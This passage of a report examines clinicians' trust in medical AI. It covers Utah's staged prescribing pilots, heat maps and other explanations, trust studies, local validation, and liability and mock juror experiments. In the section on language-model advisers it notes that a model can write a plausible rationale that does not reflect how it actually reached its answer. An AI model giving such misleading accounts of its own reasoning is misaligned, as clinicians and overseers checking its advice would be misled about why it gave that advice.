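| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

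The software moves to the next stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. Approval would not be a recommendation, since the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that it is not an endorsement of the technology. The agreement also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

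Utah's rule gives the software more autonomy only if it agrees with physicians often enough, and some checking continues however well it performs. The Copenhagen heart specialist who planned to stop checking after two months had a similar idea, but he based his plan on time alone.

The patient numbers are small for this purpose. Even if physicians would agree with the software in only 90% of all such cases, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in the first 100. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could be about 0.6%. That uncertainty may be tolerable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm whoever prescribes them, but these numbers would be a poor basis for letting software prescribe blood thinners.

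Another Utah pilot, which lets software from Legion Health renew some psychiatric drugs for stable patients, suggests that the state does consider how serious an error could be. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in advance and agree with more than 98% of them, and then review the next 1,000 afterwards. The acne software has a lower threshold, even though choosing a new treatment is closer to the core of a doctor's skill than renewing an old one. The thresholds seem to depend more on the harm an error could do than on which tasks doctors see as their own.

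The consumer group Public Citizen criticised these pilots in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning of a pathway in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A 10% sample leaves most prescriptions unchecked. Suppose the acne software wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong in a way that no patient noticed. A random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Over several months, sampling would very probably reveal a steady fault like this, but by then dozens of patients would have had the wrong treatment. Continuous review by a doctor would catch more errors but remove most of the saving in doctors' time that the pilot is meant to test.

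Agreement with physicians is also a weaker measure than it sounds, because in the first stage the two physicians review a prescription the software has already written. Approving a reasonable-looking plan is easier than thinking of a better one. A stricter test would have them choose a treatment from the same photographs and answers before seeing the software's proposal.

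## What explanations do to clinicians' trust

In clinical AI, an explanation is any information that helps users understand why a tool produced its output. For example, a sepsis alert might include a line listing the patient's fast respiratory rate and low blood pressure. Many developers add explanations because most of their models are black boxes, whose calculations are too numerous and complex for anyone to follow. They hope clinicians will trust a tool more if they can see what its output is based on.

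Explanations often do raise the trust that clinicians report. There is much less evidence that they help clinicians recognise when a tool is wrong.

### What clinicians see

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. Grad-CAM, a common way of making one, starts from a set of small grids inside the model, each recording how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. It calculates how much the score for "fracture" would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger, weights each grid by that figure, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the image. In a typical model the grid is only 7 squares by 7, so the colours are blurry. A radiographer can use the map to check whether the model responded to the right part of the wrist, but not whether it responded to the break or to something else there, such as a plaster cast.

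Tools that work from patient records often list the inputs that contributed most to a prediction. A widely used method called SHAP divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk among the inputs. If the average is 4% and the patient's risk is 19%, the list might give 7 percentage points to a blood test, 5 to respiratory rate and 3 to blood pressure. A nurse can check whether the recorded values are correct, and may notice that someone typed a respiratory rate of 42 instead of 24. But the list doesn't show that any of the inputs caused the illness, and it leaves out anything the model never received, such as how the patient looks.

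A confidence score is the tool's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. If the scores are accurate, about 80 of every 100 answers with a score of 80% will be correct, and a doctor can use the scores to decide which answers to check first. The score doesn't include the reasons behind it, and a tool can give high scores to its answers about a kind of patient that was not in its training data.

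Language-model advisers often cite sources. A doctor can open a cited guideline and see whether it supports the advice, but can't tell from the citation whether the model based its answer on that guideline, or whether it passed over another that conflicts with it. Some also write out their reasoning, which lets the doctor look for factual mistakes and weak steps. But the model can write a sensible argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

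Explanations also differ in the question they answer. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five types. Local explanations concern a single prediction, while global ones describe the model's general logic. Counterfactual explanations give the change that would alter the recommendation, such as a slightly higher kidney test result. Example-based explanations show similar past patients. The fifth type is confidence scores.

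### Why explanations might create trust

The case for explanations is that clinicians are responsible for their patients and so have good reason not to depend on advice that nobody can examine. An explanation lets a clinician check the tool's reasons against medical knowledge and accept or reject the output accordingly. Explanations should therefore raise trust in good tools and show users which outputs to doubt. In Lee and See's terms, they add information about a tool's process to what users know about its performance.

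This argument assumes that the explanation describes the model accurately. Most heat maps and lists of inputs are post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, point out that such explanations can change too much when the input changes slightly, and can give convincing justifications for wrong predictions.

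The argument also works only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations than right ones. Suppose a tool is right in 80% of cases, and a doctor finds the explanation plausible for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A plausible explanation then raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 92%, and an implausible one lowers it to 36%. But if the doctor finds the explanation plausible for 80% of the wrong answers, a plausible explanation raises the chance only to 82%, and an implausible one lowers it only to 67%. The doctor would then learn little from the explanation, however much it increased their trust.

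### Ten early studies

Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles, from a search in March 2023, for studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. They found only ten. Five reported that explanations increased trust, two that the effect varied with the explanation, and three found no effect or reached no conclusion. Seven of the ten concerned medical images:

| Participants | What the researchers did | Effect on trust |
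|---|---|---|
| 295 physicians in Taiwan | Asked how explainability affected their intention to use AI | Positive |
| 86 radiographers in the UK | Surveyed their perceptions of AI | Positive |
| 31 pathology professionals | Showed them highlighted images and asked about trust | Positive |
| 10 physicians in India | Surveyed them about an explainable brain tumour model | Positive |
| 2 physicians in the US | Had them rate three breast cancer systems | Unclear |
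| 13 radiologists in Italy | Compared their confidence with their accuracy on knee images | Little or none |
| 223 physicians in the US and Canada | Showed them X-rays with and without annotations | Little or none |

The four positive studies relied on clinicians' own accounts of what explanations did or would do for them. In the pathology study, 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. The Taiwanese physicians were more inclined to trust AI whose results they found explainable, but doctors who already liked AI may also have found it easier to understand.

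The North American experiment by Gaube and colleagues is a better test because it compared X-rays with and without annotations. The annotations hardly affected trust. They helped non-radiologist physicians diagnose more accurately, although the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.042), and they did not clearly help radiologists. Neither group became noticeably more confident in its diagnoses. Explanations can apparently make doctors' diagnoses more accurate without changing their trust.

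Naiseh and colleagues conducted two of the three studies of patient data, both with doctors and pharmacists in cancer care. In the first, some participants skipped the explanations because they found them slow to read, too complex or redundant. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm what they already thought. In the second, 41 participants found similar past cases and counterfactuals easier to understand than other types of explanation. The participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

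That last result weakens the argument most, because it is what would happen if right and wrong answers had equally plausible explanations. But it comes from one small study, and Rosenbacke and colleagues judged all ten studies to have at least a moderate risk of bias.

### Radiographers who disagreed with the heat maps

An explanation can also lower trust in a tool that is usually right. For *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) recruited 12 reporting radiographers, three from each UK nation. Reporting radiographers have extra training to write diagnoses from X-rays. The researchers built a model that sorted X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder into normal and abnormal, and used Grad-CAM to make its heat maps.

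Each radiographer assessed 18 examinations. They first looked at the X-rays and marked any abnormality, then saw the heat maps, and finally the model's diagnosis. They rated their trust from 0 to 5 after each heat map and again after the diagnosis, and reported whether the AI would have changed their mind.

The model's diagnosis matched the radiographers' majority view in 26 of 30 examinations. The heat maps did much worse. In 144 judgements where a radiographer had found something abnormal, the heat map matched all the areas the radiographer had marked in 32, some of them in 46 and none in 66. Radiographers trusted the AI more when they agreed with it, and their trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the heat maps (0.58, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with agreement with the diagnosis (0.37).

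A radiographer could see a heat map that points to the wrong place, followed by a correct diagnosis. Doubting the model is then reasonable, because it may have been right for a bad reason and could fail on the next patient. But the radiographer can't tell from the screen whether the fault lies with the model or with the method that drew the map, because Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to locate a small fracture precisely.

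The radiographers' willingness to change their diagnosis had no clear relation to their trust in the AI. They would have changed it in only 2 of 216 cases, and might have done so in another 35. All of them were experts who had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which probably made them less willing to change it.

The experiment had no group that saw diagnoses without heat maps, so it cannot show that the heat maps reduced trust overall. Rainey and colleagues also had no independent diagnoses for comparison and treated the radiographers' most common answer as correct. If the model had found a fracture that most radiographers missed, the finding would have counted as the model's mistake.

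### Newer experiments

Studies from 2026 differ on how much explanations matter compared with accuracy. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish healthcare professionals rated 16 written scenarios that varied in eight ways. Explainability had a large effect on trust (coefficient 0.63), while the AI's stated accuracy had a small one (0.10). A familiar interface and agreement within the team affected trust about as much as explainability did.

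Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether to trust a tool. They still wanted explanations in every clinical context, even when they agreed with the system, because explanations supported their own reasoning.

The two studies may be compatible. People can sincerely rank validation first and still respond more to an explanation when they judge a particular case, because an explanation, unlike an accuracy figure, is about that patient. A bare percentage in a scenario also provides much less evidence than the validation clinicians have in mind when they fill in a questionnaire. The size of each effect in the Spanish experiment also depends on how far apart the two accuracy levels were.

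An accuracy figure may be more useful if it covers patients similar to the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance to 272 participants, who may not have been clinicians. Participants made better decisions when they were shown how the AI had performed on similar past cases, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions.

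A tool's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on unusual cases. Suppose a tool has assessed 1,000 patients and was right about 900 of them, or 90%. It was right about 855 of the 900 common cases (95%), but only 45 of the 100 patients with an unusual condition (45%). A doctor whose patient has that condition should trust the tool much less than its 90% accuracy suggests, and a record of how it performed on similar cases would show this.

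Participants in Wang's experiment made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. The display gave them evidence about when the AI failed, which they could use without knowing why it failed. This is closer to learning from a tool's track record than to following its reasoning, and it may work better for that reason.

In an experiment summarised in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), visual annotations also helped clinicians make better use of AI advice. Clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice, so the annotations could have improved their results just by making them more willing to follow the advice. The same annotations might do harm with a less accurate tool.

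### Explanations that disagree with each other

Two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction by the same model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. For example, a model might put a patient's risk at 30% if they have a fast respiratory rate, low blood oxygen or both, and at 5% if they have neither. For a patient with both signs, one method removes each sign on its own and measures how far the risk falls. The risk stays at 30% because the other sign is still present, so both signs get an importance of zero. SHAP adds the signs in every possible order and averages their effects, which gives each sign 12.5 of the 25 extra percentage points. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things, but a nurse who saw both might well think that one method was broken.

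Rahman and colleagues tested how clinicians react to such differences. Between February and July 2024, they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, the top factor from the first method matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, while none of the factors from the second method did. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

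The disagreement didn't greatly worry the clinicians, as long as the alert was correct. They would examine the patient anyway, and some said different evidence often leads to the same decision. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". But three participants found ambiguous factors confusing, and one doctor said information out of context could be enough to make him less certain.

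This tolerance may not hold on a real ward, because Rahman and colleagues showed only correct alerts. Ward staff don't yet know whether an alert is correct, and they might use the explanation to decide. If one list points to breathing and the other to how long the patient has been in hospital, the nurse can't settle the difference by knowing that the prediction was right.

The interviews also suggest that explanations matter most when a tool is new. Participants thought trust would come to depend on repeated use and accurate predictions. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations become less important as users grow familiar with a tool, particularly if they are experts. Consistent with this, the clinicians who came to trust the TREWS sepsis system cared little about how its model worked.

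The conclusion is plausible but rests on participants' expectations. Rahman and colleagues interviewed each of the 14 participants once. Eleven had used decision support systems, but none of those systems used AI.

Participants wanted fewer explanations for simple decisions, such as allocating beds, than for difficult diagnoses. Two thought junior staff needed explanations most, because they are still learning to interpret a patient's signs. Half the participants asked for explanations to be short and optional.

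### Juniors and experts with the same display

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) observed what junior and senior clinicians did with explanations from a tool called AICare. The tool predicts whether a patient on long-term dialysis will die within a year, or whether a woman expecting more than one baby will give birth early. It shows the risk as a curve over the patient's visits, with a ranked list of the inputs that shaped it. A separate language model, DeepSeek, writes a short summary of these figures after the prediction is complete, although the summary reads like the tool's own reasoning.

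The 16 participants came from three Chinese hospital departments and included doctors, nurses and medical students. Each assessed ten past cases, five with AICare and five with only the patient's records. The researchers deliberately included some cases that the model had got wrong.

In screen recordings from nine senior and three junior clinicians, the seniors explored the display much more. They inspected points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and switched between past and current data 1.7 times, compared with 0.4. Seniors took slightly longer with AICare than without it and juniors were faster with it, but neither difference was statistically clear.

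Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts used the display to challenge the model, while juniors used it to structure their analysis. One junior doctor said he would look at the overall curve first to judge the patient's risk. A chief physician compared the tool's logic with her own and criticised its cluttered charts. The difference makes sense, because experts can test the model against their own view of the case. But there were only three juniors, and the recordings can't show whether someone used the curve to organise their thoughts or simply accepted it. Zhu and colleagues warn that juniors may treat the output as a conclusion.

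Participants felt more confident in their assessments with AICare. Their average rating rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5, and they found the work less demanding. Whether they became more accurate is unclear. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight clinicians, and their percentages correspond to these numbers of correct assessments:

| | With AICare | Without AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior clinicians | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
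| Three junior clinicians | 9 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| All eight | 29 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

Chance could easily explain all of these differences. A difference of two cases is far too small to show that AICare made juniors more confident and less accurate, which would be a dangerous combination. The study also compared AICare with no AI, so the extra confidence may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

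The interviews show that an explanation can win or lose trust. One doctor usually focused on albumin and potassium in dialysis patients. When AICare emphasised sodium and a hormone that controls calcium, she said it "opened up my thinking" and would prompt her to look at the research. But the chief physician distrusted the tool when it prioritised a kidney marker in a way that contradicted conventional knowledge.

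Another chief physician had seen the written summary mention a digestive disease that was not in the record. In her view, a doctor cannot trust a tool whose conclusion contradicts clinical common sense. The error was real, but it was in DeepSeek's summary, and the risk prediction it explained might still have been sound. When a tool adds an explanation to its prediction, clinicians may find errors in either one.

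Plausibility is also an imperfect test of whether a reason is true. Clinicians who reject every unfamiliar reason will avoid some errors, but they will also miss any real patterns the model has detected that are not yet known in medicine. The doctor who planned to read about sodium responded better, though few people have time to read during a clinic.

### Uses of explanations besides trust

Explanations can help staff find errors in the data a tool used. A mistyped respiratory rate is easy to spot when it is at the top of a list of reasons, and a nurse can correct it without understanding the model. An obstetrician using AICare questioned how it filled in missing values. She could do so only because the display showed that the tool relied on those values.

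Developers and hospitals can use heat maps to look for errors across many cases. One heat map centred on a plaster cast proves little, but if heat maps repeatedly highlight casts, the model may be relying on them, and the developer can check by testing it on X-rays without casts.

Explanations can also help clinicians decide what to do. Twelve of the 14 participants in Rahman and colleagues' study said explanations could prompt them to review a patient and would be one consideration among others. They wanted trends in vital signs, which they could act on, and saw little use in being told that a long hospital stay raises the risk of complications. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians similarly wanted to know how to use an output and act on it,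 whereas the AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures more.

Finally, an explanation can help a clinician justify a decision to someone else. A nurse who pages a doctor at night can report that the patient's respiratory rate has risen from 16 to 26 in four hours, which is more useful to the doctor than a risk score of 19%. The doctor can judge that reason without trusting the tool, or even knowing one was involved.

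Explanations can also be too persuasive. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that these tools become "bargaining chips" within clinical teams, because people will always trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. If a nurse is worried about a patient whose numbers look normal, a list of reassuring values could make it harder for her to get a doctor to come.

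## Colleagues, employers and responsibility for errors

A nurse on her first shift with a sepsis tool has never seen it succeed or fail, and she has no time to read the research behind it. She may still trust it because a senior colleague does, or because the hospital has approved it. She may also be wary of it because, if it is wrong, her colleagues, her managers and possibly a court will judge whether she should have followed it.

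### Trust based on other people's judgement

*Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* draws on interviews with 22 staff at eight Jordanian institutions between November 2025 and February 2026. Nurses often mentioned the hospital's approval. A senior oncology nurse said her trust in a tool would depend on whether the people responsible for her hospital trusted it, explaining, "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." Senior doctors wanted to see a tool perform well first, while some junior doctors were keener from the start. One junior doctor, in his second year of emergency medicine, compared AI to "a silent supervisor".

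It makes sense for staff to rely on other people's judgement, just as nurses use the hospital's thermometers without testing them. But many recommendations can rest on very little evidence. Suppose a department head tries a tool on 20 scans, likes it and tells five colleagues, who all recommend it to a new registrar. The registrar has heard five recommendations, all based on the same 20 scans.

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, asked 18 radiologists what shaped their trust in AI. The radiologists worked at a cancer hospital in Amsterdam and a city hospital in Zurich, and all had experience with AI. The interviews lasted about half an hour and covered the user, the system, its developer, ethics and patients. The researchers then counted how many people raised each theme:

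| Theme | Radiologists who raised it |
|---|---|
| Speed and time saved | 18 (100%) |
| Accuracy and reliability | 17 (94%) |
| The institution behind the tool | 16 (89%) |
| Human oversight | 15 (83%) |
| Ease of use | 13 (72%) |
| Fit with the workflow | 12 (67%) |
| Published evidence of performance | 11 (61%) |
| Colleagues' opinions | 10 (56%) |
| Clinicians' involvement in building or testing the tool | 10 (56%) |
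| Transparency | 9 (50%) |

The radiologists preferred tools from large universities, university hospitals and non-commercial research bodies to those from private companies. Their trust rose further if a reputable hospital had adopted the tool, a major radiological society had endorsed it, or it had European certification. Those who mentioned colleagues were influenced mainly by the good experiences of people they knew or respected.

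All 18 said that speed affected how likely they were to use a tool, which concerns acceptance more than trust. One said of an accurate tool that "if it takes ten minutes per scan, you still wouldn't use it". Three others said they would give up some time if patients benefited.

These counts show how many people raised a theme, but not how much it mattered to them. More radiologists mentioned the institution behind a tool (16) than published evidence (11), but that doesn't mean reputation matters more than evidence. Most ranked accuracy and reliability as the most important criteria. Two said that they might try a tool because of a good name, but that whether they kept using it would depend on how well it performed.

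The interview questions also affect the counts. The interviewers had planned to ask about developers' reputation, and people usually have something to say about a topic when asked. The 56% figure for colleagues' influence, however, may be too low, because people don't always notice that they have picked up an opinion from someone else.

With 18 people, the percentages would be imprecise even if the researchers had chosen the radiologists at random. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 99% for the institution and from 31% to 78% for colleagues. But the participants were volunteers, and seven had helped to train, test or develop AI. They also worked at university hospitals, so their preference for tools from universities may partly be a preference for people like themselves. Chupetlovska and colleagues present the counts only as description. The interviews are more useful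 for learning what radiologists consider, and why, than for estimating how many elsewhere would agree.

### Certification and local validation

Some staff let a regulator decide whether a tool deserves trust. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, sent a survey to 105 Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, and 47 replied. Of these, 25 (53%) would trust AI assessments of screening images to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 (38%) were uncertain and 4 (9%) would trust them little.

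In their comments, respondents disagreed about how much they needed to know about a certified system. One radiologist thought colleagues did not need to study how a system was built once it was approved. Another pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics of magnetic resonance imaging, which they use all the time. Others wanted to know more about how a system reached its stated accuracy. One wrote that "you need to test the system on your own material first". About three quarters of the respondents said that information about the training data would help them decide whether to trust a system, but only about a third said the same of its code or algorithms.

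Respondents' trust in AI was not clearly related to their experience with it or to how highly they rated their knowledge of it, but a survey of 47 people could easily miss a modest relationship.

Certification cannot guarantee that a tool works well everywhere, so many staff ask for local validation. The chest scan tool in Brisbane had regulatory approval, but radiologists still lost patience with its false positives. Bergquist, Rolandsson and colleagues (2023), in *Trust and stakeholder perspectives on the implementation of AI tools*, interviewed 25 people at a large Swedish university hospital and organisations that work with it. One interviewee said that all AI systems needed clinical testing in the hospital's own environment: "We cannot just buy them and trust them."

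The Jordanian interviews suggest what such a test should look for. An infectious disease specialist said antibiotic resistance differs between Jordan and the United States, so a tool trained on American prescribing could recommend the wrong drug. A hospital pharmacist said tools often misjudge kidney function in elderly Jordanians, which affects the recommended doses. Another pharmacist described a tool that recommended a standard dose without accounting for a patient's herbal medicines.

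Many of the Jordanian participants were talking about AI they expected to use in future, so they were mostly warning of problems rather than reporting measured failures. Local validation would catch some of these problems more easily than others. A hospital can compare a tool's antibiotic advice with its own laboratory results. But patients often don't tell staff about herbal medicines, so both the tool and a test on the hospital's records could miss the danger.

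A local test also has to include enough patients with the condition. Suppose a supplier reports that its tool finds 90% of brain bleeds. A hospital tests the tool on 400 of its own scans, 20 of which show a bleed, and the tool finds 16 (80%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%, so the hospital can't tell whether the tool performs worse there. If the tool had found 160 of 200 bleeds, the interval would be 74% to 85%, and the hospital would have good reason to doubt the supplier's figure. A small hospital might need years to collect 200 bleeds, so it would do better to pool its cases with those of similar hospitals.

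Tests of an AI tool need to include the staff who use it, because patients' care depends on what staff do with its output. One interviewee in Bergquist and colleagues' study thought the main reason AI was not yet in routine use was that nobody knew how radiologists would work with it. A local test could have radiologists read the same scans with and without the tool.

Taking part in testing a tool may itself increase staff's trust in it. Ten of the 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich were more likely to trust a tool that clinicians had helped to build or test. Of the 47 Swedish respondents, 30 (64%) said they would trust a system more if it kept learning from breast radiologists' own assessments. Such a system could adapt to local patients and equipment but also learn the radiologists' mistakes. It would then match their assessments more often without necessarily finding more cancers.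 Every change to the system would also make the original validation less relevant.

### Who answers for an error

A good local test reduces errors but doesn't settle who is responsible for the rest. A consultant psychiatrist in the Jordanian study assumed that, as the clinician in charge, they would probably be liable for following harmful AI advice. The psychiatrist did not know whether the hospital or the software company would also be liable, and said the lack of an answer in Jordanian law made every AI-assisted decision feel like "standing on sand".

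The senior cardiologist who wanted proof that a tool worked in his hospital said that deciding whether to follow an AI was "not a level playing field". If he overrode it and the patient came to harm, he said, people would ask why he had not followed it, yet he would still be responsible as the professional if he followed it and it was wrong.

A clinician can be blamed for following a wrong recommendation from an AI tool or for rejecting a right one. Rejecting a wrong recommendation brings little credit, because the patient is unharmed and colleagues may never learn of it.

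In much of Europe, legal liability still depends first on the clinician's own conduct. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review that discusses Romanian practice, explains that radiologists are liable if their actions harmed a patient and they were at fault. Defects in medical equipment fall under separate rules. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient harmed by a defective AI tool may then be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, but a negligent doctor can still be liable.

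As of 2020, courts in the UK and Ireland seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*. Responsibility stayed with whoever made the final decision, usually the clinician, even when the tool's advice strongly influenced that decision.

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for AI-related errors. In Chupetlovska and colleagues' interviews with 18 radiologists, nine were willing to take full responsibility, four thought developers or producers should be accountable, and four were unsure. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

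Doctors who insist on the final say also make it easier to hold them responsible. Fifteen of the 18 radiologists wanted humans to keep control over diagnosis. Chupetlovska and colleagues doubt that busy radiologists will always review AI outputs carefully, particularly if a tool seems reliable. A radiologist could then be legally responsible for checking every result without enough time to do it.

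### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Fault-based law does not specify what a careful doctor would do with an AI's advice. In the United States, a jury often has to decide this, and several experiments have tested how ordinary people might decide.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology professor at Brown. The researchers presented more than 1,300 people with descriptions of two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI made errors.

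2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the shares of participants who sided with the patient against the radiologist:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
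| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |

Participants judged radiologists more harshly if the AI had found something the radiologists missed. If the AI had missed it too, that didn't clearly help the radiologist unless participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people who aren't told this rate may assume that AI gets everything right.

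The harsher judgement has some basis. If software found the bleed, the bleed was visible on the scan, and the radiologist had received a warning. But jurors see an unrepresentative case. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 AI flags in a year and is right about 95 of them. None of those 95 patients has a reason to sue over the dismissed flag, so a jury would hear only about one of the other five. It would not see the 95 false flags that made dismissing the correct one seem sensible. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want the jury to know what share of the tool's flags are false, which was 86% on ward B in the earlier example.

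The way a radiologist works with the tool may also affect how people judge their errors. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the images either once, after the AI had flagged them, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the images once, compared with 53% when they read them twice.

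The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so participants must have given credit for the extra effort. The experiment doesn't show that a second reading catches more bleeds. But a first reading without AI leaves a record of the radiologist's independent opinion, which could help the hospital see how often the tool changes people's minds. The extra reading also takes time, which the radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich wanted AI to save.

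Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and a physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story. According to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the US evidence suggests that lay jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject AI advice. Legal scholars had argued instead that following non-standard AI advice would increase a doctor's liability.

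In some countries, courts decide such cases without jurors and appoint an expert, who may know how often these tools are wrong. Tacconelli and colleagues ran a randomised trial to find out whether the American pattern extends to these legal systems, and they conclude that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability.

Participants in these experiments read a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other before they decide. The experiments are therefore better at showing that AI changes how people assign blame than at predicting how often a radiologist would lose in court.

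Staff may also lose standing when AI catches their mistakes in time. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot, and showed them a technician at work. Participants thought less of a technician who made an error, even if AI corrected it and the scan succeeded. Their trust in the AI hardly depended on how the technician performed. Staff can therefore have a reason to dislike even a very accurate tool, because it can make them look worse while protecting patients.

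### Justifying decisions to colleagues

Staff routinely have to justify their clinical decisions to colleagues, though few of those decisions end up in court. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) argues that researchers have focused too much on the individual user's view of an AI system. It argues that trust also depends on organisational accountability, meaning that staff can show each other and the hospital that they acted properly.

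The argument is based on three ethnographic studies of breast cancer specialists at work. The first followed radiologists in the UK screening programme, where two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays before she was recalled or cleared. The second followed meetings before and after surgery, in which specialists from several fields combined their findings into a treatment plan. The third followed a trial of decision support software for reading the X-rays.

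In these settings, an explanation has to suit the person who asks for it. Procter and colleagues contrast formal accounts, such as minutes and written explanations, with situated accounts, which people adapt to their listener. A radiologist who recommends a biopsy might describe the shape of a lump to another radiologist and its exact position to the surgeon. If the surgeon still doesn't understand, the radiologist can try again. Often nobody asks, because colleagues with the same training can see why the decision makes sense.

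A heat map is closer to a formal account, since it looks the same to everyone and can't be used to answer follow-up questions. The radiologist has to turn it into reasons that the rest of the team will accept. "The software marked it" would probably not satisfy a surgeon about to operate, and the radiologist's reputation would suffer if the mark proved wrong.

Procter and colleagues also cite a study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s by the sociologists Garfinkel and Bittner. The clinic's records looked badly incomplete to the researchers, but staff could make sense of them because they knew the patients, the people who had written the notes and the clinic's usual procedures. An AI tool that has only the records lacks this background, so colleagues may hesitate to accept its conclusion until someone with that background vouches for it.

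Much of the fieldwork is old, which Procter and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Publications on the screening studies date from 2002 to 2010, when software was far less capable than it is today. They reply that the need to justify decisions to colleagues remains even as technology changes. This is convincing for treatment meetings, where a surgeon still needs a reason to operate, but less certain for routine tasks. Doctors rarely ask a laboratory to explain how its machine measured a patient's potassium, and they might one day treat a very reliable image-reading tool the same way.

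The studies describe how staff justify their decisions but don't measure how much this affects their trust. Still, the need to justify decisions helps explain why a doctor might believe in a tool and not use it. Chupetlovska and colleagues note that a radiologist may personally trust a tool but refuse to use it until the hospital has formally validated it. The radiologist can then point to the validation if a colleague objects.

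### Monitoring and required use

Hospitals can also use software to monitor their staff. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their behaviour was being tracked. "Tracking" can mean anything from a log of who opened a patient's record to a camera in the corridor, so the figure is better evidence of how common the feeling is than of what hospitals do.

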